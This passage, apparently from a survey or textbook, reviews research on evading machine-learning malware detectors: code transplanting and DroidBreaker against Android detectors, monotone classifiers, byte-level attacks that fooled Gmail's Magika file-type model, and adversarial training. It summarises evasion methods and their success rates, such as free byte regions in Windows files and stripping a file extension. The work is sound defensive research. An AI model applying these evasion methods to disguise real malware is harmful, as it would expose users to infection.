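The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software failed. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded in 73.3% to 89.5% of cases. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the software's errors to bugs in a research tool, which seems fair, though a real attacker would also need a working tool.

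An attacker had to add more than 50 features to an app, on average, to evade Sec-SVM. But altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Most altered apps also stayed within the normal range for harmless apps on measures such as size. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features exaggerates how much protection Sec-SVM gives.

Sec-SVM also detected less malware than DREBIN before any attack. Of the 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. An attacker with several unaltered apps to choose from could therefore have gotten one past Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, more easily than past DREBIN.

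The experiment's weakest part is its check that the altered apps still worked. The researchers installed and started each one on an emulator (a simulated phone). They describe this as a basic test for serious damage, and it can't show that the malware still did its original harm.

### A retest with stricter checks

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the published attack on 100 malicious apps per detector. The attack built only four altered apps for DREBIN, all of which failed when started, and none for Sec-SVM. The researchers found two faults in the software, fixed them one at a time and applied three increasingly strict tests. The strictest compared the system functions that the original and altered apps called while running on a real phone. The table also includes the researchers' own attack, DroidBreaker.

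| Attack | Installed | Ran without a fatal error | Made the expected system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplanting, first fault fixed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplanting, both faults fixed | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(Their text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.) The second row is the most worrying for earlier research, because every app passed the installation test but none of those tested further could run. Changes in Android and its tools may explain some of the gap between these results and those from 2020, since Scano and colleagues found that the attack depended heavily on the software versions they used.

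The transplanting attack also had side effects. It was expected to add an average of 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps had 20.7 and 26.6 altered features because the software also brought in code that the transplanted pieces depended on. The apps grew by about 24%. DroidBreaker makes much smaller edits and can also hide items that the malware already contains. It changed an average of 1.0 feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, as few as an idealised attack that edits the feature vector directly. Large side effects therefore seem to come from transplanting whole blocks of code rather than from anything inherent to Android apps.

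Stricter testing also widens the gap between two attacks that use only the detector's output. With 40 queries, DroidBreaker evaded four detectors in 94% to 100% of cases on the older of two app collections, compared with 70% to 93% for the earlier AdvDroidZero. After discounting for apps that no longer behaved as they should, the estimates were 86% to 92% for DroidBreaker and 40% to 53% for AdvDroidZero.

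The strictest test ran each app for four minutes, so it would miss harmful behavior that starts later or waits for a command. It can also wrongly fail an app. Scano and colleagues attribute two of DroidBreaker's four failures to the monitoring software and the other two to apps that break when anyone unpacks and rebuilds them, even without changes.

### Whether a disguise must survive cleaning and inspection

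Scano and colleagues accept the first two of the four conditions, but argue that robustness to preprocessing and plausibility should not be strict requirements.

They point out that no machine-learning malware detector yet does the preprocessing that earlier papers call trivial. Recognising code that never runs is difficult without running the app, and mistakes are likely. Pierazzi and colleagues would reply that defenders improve their systems. Features that are easy to clean away are usually the first to change, so an attack that relies on them may not last.

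On plausibility, Scano and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found no compelling case where an attacker needs an imperceptible change. Getting past a detector is a different goal from fooling an analyst. Scano and colleagues add that nobody had asked analysts whether transplanted code looks genuine, and that the always-false conditions in the 2020 attack are themselves obfuscation, meaning code written to be hard to understand.

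The case for plausibility is strongest when an attacker disguises apps in bulk. Pierazzi and colleagues imagine a criminal service that does this for customers. They note that antivirus companies often flag apps merely for being obfuscated, so a service that obfuscated everything could draw attention to its apps. *REPLICANT*, a 2026 study of learned attacks, keeps all four conditions, but Pierazzi and Cavallaro worked on both papers. *REPLICANT* also treats transplanted code as plausible because it comes from real apps, which is the assumption in dispute.

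DroidBreaker's results on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 commercial scanners, offer some evidence. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware, 22% flagged it when only the digital signature was changed, and 13% flagged it after DroidBreaker's edits. Many commercial scanners evidently don't undo such edits, which supports Scano and colleagues, at least for current defences. But 13% of 70 is about nine scanners, and the 2020 study counted any app with at least four detections as malware, so a defender who pooled the scanners' verdicts would still catch many of these apps.

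Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing matter more for how long an attack keeps working than for whether it works today. Robustness is easier to check, because anyone can run a named cleaning program and report how many disguises survive. Researchers could therefore measure it instead of requiring it of every attack. Checking plausibility would take a study with analysts, and until someone does one, claims that an attack satisfies it are mostly guesswork.

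### Learned attack policies

The transplanting attack treats each app as a new problem. *REPLICANT* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a program to disguise apps in general. The program chooses which piece of code to add next and when to test the result on the detector. It is trained on a substitute detector, and when it attacks the real one, the only feedback it receives is whether each attempt was classified as malware.

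The study separates an attacker's strategy from the attacker's materials by having every attack choose from the same collection of code pieces, 3,143 of which affect DREBIN's features. It combined seven kinds of detector with three sets of features and different training data to get 1,764 pairings of substitute and target detectors. The table shows how often three of the strategies succeeded within 20 queries.

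| Strategy | Substitute of the same kind as the target | All pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' selection method | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% |

The last row may be the most important. An attacker who adds random pieces of harmless code succeeds almost 60% of the time, so most of the danger comes from being able to add code at all. Learning which code to add raises the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

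Learning helps more when the attacker can't see the target. The same policy got only 43.3% of the disguised apps past the target when it was used for an ordinary transfer attack. Being able to keep adding code after a failed attempt made the policy much more successful.

The researchers calculated these rates on feature vectors, using an advance record of which features each piece of code adds, and did not rebuild the apps for every attempt. In Scano and colleagues' retest, about four times as many features changed as expected for DREBIN, and many rebuilt apps malfunctioned. Success rates with working apps could therefore be quite different.

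The researchers also used the learned attacks for adversarial training. After 15 rounds, a version of the attack with access to the detector's internals succeeded only 9.9% of the time. This protection depended on knowing which pieces of code the attacker had. In another test, they trained the detectors against half of the pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3%.

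### A competition that scores vectors and apps separately

A 2025 competition run by ELSA, a European network for AI safety research, tested Android malware detectors against both kinds of attack. In the first track, the attacker could change a limited number of entries in the DREBIN vector, even if no real app could produce the result. In the second, the attacker had to modify real apps. A third track measured how well detectors worked on newer apps. Detectors qualified only if they flagged at most 1% of harmless apps.

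Separate scores are useful because a detector's results can differ between the two tracks. A detector might do badly in the first track because of changes that no real app could have, or do well in the second only because the tool for modifying apps worked poorly.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won the competition with DeepTrust, a sequence of several neural networks trained in different ways, some on altered vectors. Each network either classifies the app or passes it to the next. Gradual changes to an app may suddenly switch which network classifies it, so an attacker's progress against one network can be wasted.

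DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in the first track and 217% in the second. These margins are relative, so they don't show how much malware still got through. For example, a detector that caught 36.6% of disguised malware would beat one that caught 10% by 266%. The competition used standard attacks for all entrants, and an attack designed around DeepTrust's sequence might evade it more often.

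### A score that additions cannot lower

The difference between adding and removing features also suggests using a monotone classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. This defence doesn't depend on predicting which code an attacker will add. A linear model like DREBIN is monotone if none of its weights are negative.

Suppose a monotone detector flags every app that scores at least τ, and an attacker adds items to a flagged app x to get x′. Then

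score(x′) ≥ score(x) ≥ τ

so the detector flags the altered app too. The argument doesn't limit the number of additions or assume that the attacker is ignorant of the model. It also covers side effects, because they are additions as well. In the weather example, setting the two negative weights to zero would mean that the transplanted screen raised the malware score by 0.5.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a general version of this argument for Windows programs. They start by listing the edits an attacker can make. If the classifier is monotone and none of these edits can lower any feature, no sequence of them can change a "malicious" verdict to "harmless".

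A monotone classifier's guarantee depends on its features. In the earlier traffic example, adding five small packets lowered the mean packet size from 500 bytes to 367, so a monotone classifier that used the mean would offer no guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues make the same point about features that record proportions. Yes-or-no features like DREBIN's avoid the problem because adding one item never removes another.

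They also prove a converse, that anyone can rewrite a robust detector as a monotone classifier on some new set of features. This doesn't help anyone build a robust detector, because the theorem allows the only feature to be the detector's own verdict.

### What the guarantee costs

In a monotone detector, no item in an app can count as evidence that the app is harmless. A harmless app that contains every item found in a piece of malware must therefore score at least as high as the malware, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 items, but only 3% when they used every item in each app.

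The detector MalSets has no fixed list of items. It uses a language model to turn each item's name into numbers, including names that never occurred in the training data. This matters because apps change quickly. In the data used to evaluate MalSets, 85% of the distinct items from the test period were absent from the training year.

A small neural network then converts each item into 200 non-negative numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value across the app's items. With just two positions, for example, items with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) would give (0.9, 0.4). Adding an item with (0.3, 0.3) changes nothing, and adding one with (0.1, 0.7) raises the result to (0.9, 0.7). Adding an item can never lower either number. The final score is a weighted sum of the 200 values with no negative weights, so the whole detector is monotone. Older monotone networks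 required restrictions on the weights in every layer, which leaves them less flexible in what they can learn.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps. Each month, analysts labelled 400 new apps for retraining. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Type of model | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
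|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets' design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The monotone version of MalSets loses a fifth of its score but still slightly beats the ordinary versions of the other three. An attacker who could see inside the model and add up to 100 pieces of code evaded the ordinary version of MalSets 96.5% of the time and the monotone version 0% of the time. The 0% follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

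Retraining narrows the difference. In another test, the attacker disguised every piece of malware, and the analysts' monthly labels included disguised apps. The ordinary version scored 36.7 if the attacker stopped just past the threshold and 30.3 if the attacker went further. The monotone version scored 38.4 in both cases. For a defender who can label and retrain this often, the monotone version is worth using only if a large share of malware uses such disguises. A defender who rarely retrains has a stronger reason to use it.

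### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector already flags. MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4, so it makes many errors on unaltered apps, and an attacker whose malware goes undetected does not need to add anything to it.

Some edits swap one item for another. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a program that calls CreateFileEx instead of CreateFile, a similar Windows function. One count rises and the other falls, so the score may drop. Counting both calls together solves this case. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from example attacks. It protects only against the kinds of edit in those examples, so they describe it as empirically robust rather than certified.

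Pierazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another way around a monotone detector. The attacker could put only the malware's essential code into a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to the malware. The detector must score the combined app at least as high as the malicious code alone, but that code might have too few suspicious items to trigger an alarm.

Obfuscation is a more immediate problem, because it can change a feature from 1 to 0 while the malicious behaviour stays the same. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model, and consider removing malicious features without breaking the app an open problem. DroidBreaker can hide function calls, component names and web addresses from detectors that only read the code, and 46 of the 50 apps tested still behaved as expected. Neither study tried DroidBreaker on a monotone detector, but the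 proof no longer applies once an attacker can hide features as well as add them.

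## File bytes: the file-type model in Gmail's malware scanner

DREBIN reduces an app to a list of the items it contains. Some other detectors read a file's raw bytes instead. The limits on an attacker's changes that suit pixels don't suit bytes, even though a byte and a pixel's brightness are both whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### Why a byte is not like a pixel

A pixel with a brightness of 116 looks almost the same as one with 117, but in the machine code of most PCs, byte 116 can mean "jump if two values are equal" and byte 117 "jump if they differ". In a text file, the same two bytes are the letters "t" and "u", while the byte values of capital "A" and small "a" differ by 32.

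*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) therefore treated bytes as categories. Its neural network, MalConv, reads whole Windows programs and represents each byte value by a learned embedding of eight numbers.

An attack on such a model has the same problem as one that tries to turn TCP into UDP. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which byte 0 has the embedding (1, 2) and byte 1 has (1, 5). A gradient step moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), which matches no byte, so the attack picks the nearest valid one, byte 1. After a smaller step, to (1, 3), the nearest byte would still have been byte 0.

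A byte's position also matters because program files contain pointers, numbers that give the location of other parts of the file. An extra byte near the start shifts everything after it and can make the pointers wrong. Replacing a single byte can also crash a program, even when, as Ling and colleagues note, the file's format stays valid.

Limiting the size of each change therefore makes little sense for bytes. The natural limit is on the number of changed bytes (L0), together with a list of the places where changes are safe. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of certified defences, also counts insertions and deletions.

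The number of bytes changed is only a rough guide to the attacker's effort, as is the number of items added to an Android app. For example, an attacker can rewrite a thousand bytes of a hidden comment in a web page without altering what visitors see. The count is still useful for comparing defences, and a model that fails after very few changes is fragile.

### Where a Windows program has room

Windows programs contain space that an attacker can fill without changing what the programs do. The table combines descriptions by Ling and colleagues and by Demetrio and colleagues.

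| Part of the file | Room for changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old DOS header | 58 of its 64 bytes | It remains for compatibility, and Windows needs only two of its fields |
| Gaps between sections | The whole gap | Each section must start at a multiple of a fixed size, so the compiler fills the gaps with zeros |
| After the last section | As much as the attacker likes | Windows doesn't load these bytes into memory |
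| Code and data | Very little without careful rewriting | The program runs or reads them |

Free space helps an attacker only if the detector reads it. Ling and colleagues describe experiments in which filling the gaps fooled MalConv with fewer changed bytes than adding to the end of the file. This may be because MalConv reads only the first two megabytes, so bytes at the end of a large program may have no effect.

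### How Gmail sorts attachments

Gmail's malware detector works in stages. It first checks each file against signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs, because running every scanner on every attachment would take too many resources.

Magika, a small neural network that Google released as open-source software in 2024, does part of the sorting. Anyone can change a file's name, so Magika predicts a file's type from its contents alone. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file, then gives a probability for each of 113 types. According to *Magika* (2024), the paper that describes it, the model takes up about one megabyte, needs about six milliseconds per file and has an average F1 score of 99%. Gmail and Google Drive use it on hundreds of billions of files a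 week.

Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious, and its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks. But if it misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could cause such an error. The team included Google employees and had Gmail's permission.

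### How few bytes it took

The attacker in this study already has a working malicious file that is new enough to pass the signature check. At the time, Gmail used the same model parameters as the public version of Magika, so white-box access was a realistic assumption because anyone could download the model and compute its gradients.

The attack uses gradients to find the most influential bytes, tries new values for them and keeps the change that helps most. Nasr and colleagues adapted it from a method for attacking language models, where the attacker also has to replace one category (a word or part of a word) with another.

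The researchers first let the attack change any byte, even if this broke the file. In a test on 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. More than half of the files needed fewer than three changes.

They then required the files to stay valid, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. The attack could change only bytes that the format leaves free, such as comments and descriptive names. It now needed 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of bytes it always succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes. Thirteen bytes are about 0.001% of a one-megabyte file, but 0.85% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads.

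Requiring valid files therefore raised the number of bytes the attack needs from 5 to 13 but didn't stop it. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file.

These rates measure how often Magika made errors, not how often malware reached an inbox. If Magika misclassifies a Word document as a spreadsheet, the file might still go to a suitable scanner. The 1,130 files came from Magika's test data, which excludes VirusTotal files that any antivirus program flagged. The rates therefore mostly describe harmless files, although they are probably similar for malicious files of the same types.

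### The test on Gmail itself

To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the ".pdf" from its name. They then sent it to an account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

The attacker had to remove the extension because Gmail also applies simple rules to file names. It immediately blocks files with names ending in ".exe" and appears to send those ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies them. Some computers need an extension to determine which program should open a file, though the altered PDF opened normally without one on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename the file.

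The test shows that the attack could work against the live service, but the paper gives no success rate for the full system. It also doesn't report what Gmail did with the same PDF when its extension was missing but its bytes were unaltered, so it's hard to tell how much the byte changes contributed.

The study is still a partial answer to Apruzzese and colleagues, who had found no reported incident involving gradients. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker would have good reason to use gradients here, since fooling a small public model is easier than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. They don't report that any criminal has done so.

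### Keeping the model secret

The obvious defense is for Gmail to replace the public model with a private one. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker would still know the private model's design and training method and could collect similar data. The attacker can then mount a transfer attack, which finds changes that fool one or more substitute models and uses them against the private one. The researchers gathered about 20 million files to train the substitutes.

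| Gmail's defence | Attacker's resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The public model | 90% success with 5 bytes |
| Retrain the same design | One substitute | 35% success with 10 bytes |
| Read slightly different parts of the file | Up to 4,096 substitutes | Over 90% success |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 512 substitutes | 20% success with 50 bytes |

Retraining alone gave some protection, but an attacker could bring the attack close to its original strength by using more substitute models. Changing the model's architecture or which bytes it reads had the same weakness. When the defense was to change the bytes, an attacker could also speed up the attack by sending test files to work out which bytes mattered.

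Adversarial training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained against still had success rates approaching 100%. At 100 billion files a week, a drop of two percentage points would mean two billion more misidentified files each week, though the real number would depend on which types people send.

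### How the secret key works

Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and uses a secret key to apply one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method, to each block. Google trains the private model on the scrambled bytes. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but those models learn from different patterns, so changes that fool them are less likely to fool Gmail's.

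Full AES uses at least ten rounds, which would destroy the patterns the model relies on. Many PDFs begin with "%PDF-1.4" or "%PDF-1.5", which differ in one byte. If two files were otherwise identical, their first blocks would differ in four of 16 bytes after one standard AES round, so most of the pattern would survive. After two rounds, all 16 would differ. This probably explains why accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds. They report that one round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

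Google has deployed this defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say the attacks in their paper no longer work there. The public version has continued to develop separately and now recognises more than 200 file types, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

An attacker needs a lot of computing power to reach even 20%. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one high-end consumer graphics card. If each substitute took as long, training 512 of them would take nearly ten years on one card, or ten days on about 350 cards. A criminal group could rent that much computing power, but it would be a large expense for one step of an attack.

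A 20% success rate is still high for someone with several malicious files. If each file had an independent 20% chance of fooling Magika, an attacker with ten files would have an 89% chance of fooling it at least once. The attacker would still have to get past the file-name rules and any other checks.

Some of the 20% may not reflect the attacker's skill, because changing many bytes at random can also fool the defended model. The scrambling spreads each change to other bytes. The defense also depends on keeping the key secret, since someone who obtained the private model and its key could attack it directly. Even without the key, someone able to send the model enough files could search for errors without using substitute models.

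### When one model decides what the others see

Other malware detectors also depend on early components to decide which files need closer inspection. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built one for Windows programs to study this dependence in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Their detector first checks signatures, then uses decision trees to classify the program without running it, and finally runs doubtful programs in an emulator and classifies their behaviour. Emulation takes about eight seconds per program, so skipping it saves a lot of time.

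The researchers compared 37 versions. Two of them show the choice most clearly.

| | Cautious version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| If the trees consider a program harmless | It still goes to the emulator | It passes at once if its estimated chance of being malware is 3.7% or less |
| Training data for the last stage | 67,611 emulator reports | 3,373 reports |
| Average time per program | At least 4 seconds | Roughly a tenth of that |
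| Under attack | The most robust version in almost every test | Fooling the trees can be enough to defeat the whole system |

Without an attack, the fast version caught about 96% of malware, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The attacks added bytes to the end of malicious programs or inserted new sections of unused content, using the free space described earlier. The fast version's last stage stopped almost none of the altered programs that got past the first two stages. It had been trained only on programs that the trees classified with low confidence, which left it with too little data.

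In the cautious version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by someone who didn't know them, perhaps because the inserted content sometimes matched a signature. They stopped only about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, so much of the protection depended on secrecy, as it did with Gmail's key.

Testing the decision trees alone would have missed most of this, because the effect of an error depends on what the system does next. In Gmail, a wrong file type can send malware to the wrong scanner, while in the fast version a low score ends the inspection. Letting only some programs skip emulation was a reasonable compromise. With a stricter limit for early clearance, the same design's detection rate for attacks was on average less than ten percentage points below the cautious version's.

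The cautious version may be less robust than these results suggest, since none of the attacks tried to change how a program behaves in the emulator. Attackers could also try to overload this version by sending many programs that pass the first two stages, because each one takes several seconds to emulate. Ponte and colleagues leave that attack to future work.

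## Whether training against unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones

Adversarial training needs thousands of adversarial examples. If a defender wants them to be working malware, each program must be edited and then run to check that it still works. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports how long this takes. AIMED, an attack that edits Windows programs and tests them in a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files), took 45.3 seconds per example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the feature vector directly, took 0.002 seconds. At these speeds, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. This difference gives defenders a reason to train on PGD examples, even if no real program could have those features.

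### Why it might work and why it might not

If every feasible version of a record lies within the norm budget, a model that copes with the worst vector in that budget also copes with the worst feasible version, as Pierazzi and colleagues' work on Android apps implied.

This argument has two weak points. First, B may not contain F, because a real edit can change a few features by a large amount, while a norm budget typically allows small changes to many features. If the defender enlarges B to include such edits, it may also include the vectors of harmless programs, which the model would then be trained to classify as malicious. Second, PGD may not find the worst vector in B, and the model may learn to resist only the vectors PGD finds.

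The other objection is that training a model to resist impossible records wastes effort and may reduce its accuracy on real ones, as Kireev and colleagues' work on costs suggested.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that training against feature-space attacks sometimes gave unsatisfactory protection against real ones. It proposed identifying "conserved features", which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, and holding them fixed in the simulated attack. This substantially reduced the problem for classifiers with yes-or-no features. The simulated attack still takes little computation, but someone has to find the conserved features first.

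### Three tasks, three answers

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared cheap and realistic training on three tasks.

| Task | Realistic attack | Cheap attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying short texts | TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms | DeepWordBug changes letters in important words |
| Detecting botnet traffic | FENCE keeps dependent features consistent | PGD |
| Detecting Windows malware | AIMED edits program files | PGD, and MOEVA with and without validity rules |

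TextFooler might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", and DeepWordBug might turn it into "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful adversarial examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. The distinction between realistic and unrealistic attacks is less clear than these figures suggest, because people who post abuse do misspell words to get past filters.

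The next table shows the share of inputs that each model classified correctly under a realistic attack. The text test used PWWS, another synonym attack, because testing a model on the attack it trained with would be less fair. The botnet test used FENCE, and the malware test used AIMED. For training against unrealistic attacks, the malware row gives the result for the model trained with PGD.

| Data | Ordinary training | Cheap training | Realistic training |
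|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training against unrealistic attacks gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training against realistic attacks gave. Generating up to four times as many DeepWordBug examples did not close the gap.

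For botnet detection, PGD training worked as well as FENCE training, although none of PGD's examples obeyed the validity rules. It also reduced ordinary performance less. On Virut, the chance that the detector scored a random botnet example above a random benign one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD training and to 71.9% with FENCE training.

The perfect scores call for some caution because the Rbot detector was weak to begin with, scoring 63.5% on the same measure, where guessing gives 50%. The results also don't show how much benign traffic the hardened detectors flag, since the measure doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100% under attack.

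**Malware.** Training on examples that take little compute to generate had almost no effect. The researchers retrained a random forest detector with 24,222 features on examples made from 1,500 malicious programs. PGD can't attack a forest directly, so they ran it on a neural network trained on the same data. With its rules switched on, MOEVA produced only examples that passed the researchers' validity checks, but training on them still left the forest at 75.8%, slightly worse than before. Raising the number of these low-compute examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

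### Direction, size and choice of features

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks make. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks push an example in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. "Aggressiveness" measures how far an attack moves an example:

aggressiveness = (distance moved) / (distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class)

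An attack that moves a malicious program 5 units when the nearest such harmless program is 10 units away has an aggressiveness of 0.5.

| Task | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic attacks | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (two datasets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

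The malware result fits this explanation well. AIMED moved programs about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, and in a different direction. Set B, which takes less compute to produce, therefore did not contain the realistic attacks, so the argument for training on it never applied. AIMED also altered many features that record which system functions a program imports, while MOEVA changed only features that count byte values. MOEVA's examples obeyed the rules but did not resemble what AIMED does to a file.

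The direction and size of the changes that attacks make to examples don't explain why training against unrealistic attacks worked better on botnets than on text. Realistic and unrealistic attacks moved examples in about equally similar directions in both tasks, and the sizes of their changes matched more closely for text. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did, which the researchers describe as a small difference.

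The choice of features may be a better explanation. In the botnet case the researchers examined, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that learns not to rely on it is protected from both. Text has no single feature like this. The researchers found that TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug would not cover some of TextFooler's examples.

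Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. This goes further than their experiments show, since they increased the number of examples only fourfold and only for text and malware. PGD could have made millions of malware examples in the time AIMED took to make 1,500. Even so, more examples from the wrong region seem unlikely to help.

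### Image budgets in a malware detector

Malware changes from month to month, so detectors need regular retraining. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a detector designed for this. Each month, AdvDA trains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones, and learns to represent both groups similarly. The researchers trained it on one month's data and tested it on the next month's, five times, with malware from 2024.

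The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The PGD attack changes each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255. These limits come from DART, a defence for image classifiers, so they follow a convention in image research and are unrelated to what an attacker can do to a program. Such detectors usually turn each byte into one grey pixel. If this one does, PGD changes the value of each byte of machine code by at most 2 or 8, but even a change of 1 can reverse an instruction's meaning.

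The realistic attack, MalGuise, rewrites the program itself. It replaces a function call with a jump to a new section of the file. That section contains the original call, some instructions that do nothing and a jump back. MalGuise tries this on different calls and keeps the edits that lower the detector's malware score, without access to the detector's internals.

The table shows a selection of the defences, averaged over the five months and over false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

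| Trained against | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new programs | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new programs only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

PGD training worked against PGD, especially when the training and attack budgets matched. When both were 2/255, training cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 3.2%. But across all six versions of PGD training, MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, much the same as with no defence. Training at 8/255 also lowered the detector's detection rate on unaltered malware by almost 13 percentage points. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD.

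Li and colleagues advise defenders to match their defence to the attack they expect, and recommend PGD training against an attacker who knows the model's internals. This confuses what the attacker knows with what the attacker can change. An attacker who knows every parameter of the detector still has to submit a program, but PGD produces only an altered image. To use that image, the attacker would have to tamper with the detector's step for converting programs to images. PGD's 100% success against the MalGuise-trained detectors is therefore a weak reason to avoid those detectors.

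The MalGuise rates are less certain than the averages suggest. The researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, so that they could compare the versions on the same programs. One version caught just 31.3% of unaltered malware, so the tests used only the malware that was easiest to detect, between 54 and 541 programs per test. MalGuise might succeed more often with typical malware. It succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes.

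The realistic defence was also faster. Training on MalGuise versions of the new programs took 0.76 hours per month, compared with 0.90 hours for the PGD training in the table, though MalGuise ran on 30 parallel workers and so used more computing power in total. Attacking the old programs as well raised the time to 18.4 hours and made the detector perform badly on unaltered malware.

### Editing the report instead of the program

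A defender can also simulate realistic edits without building the edited programs. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues did this in *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) for a model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including which files it opened, which commands it ran and which system functions it looked up.

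Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that edits these reports. It may make only changes that an attacker could also produce by modifying the program:

- It can add entries of any kind, because a program can always do something extra.
- It can replace most entries, such as file names, but not system functions.
- It can't remove entries, because the malware may need those actions.

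If the attacker renames "malicious.exe" to "hello.exe", it makes the same change everywhere else in the report. After each round of attacks, the model trains on the original reports and the altered ones, including those that failed to fool it. The researchers ran 15 rounds, then trained a new attacker from scratch to test the model on unseen reports.

The table gives this attacker's success rates. It could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes, and an average report has about 1,000 entries.

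| Training | Malware or harmless, 1,000 / 2,000 changes | Which malware family, 1,000 / 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% / 80.2% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% / 71.8% | 99.5% / 99.8% |
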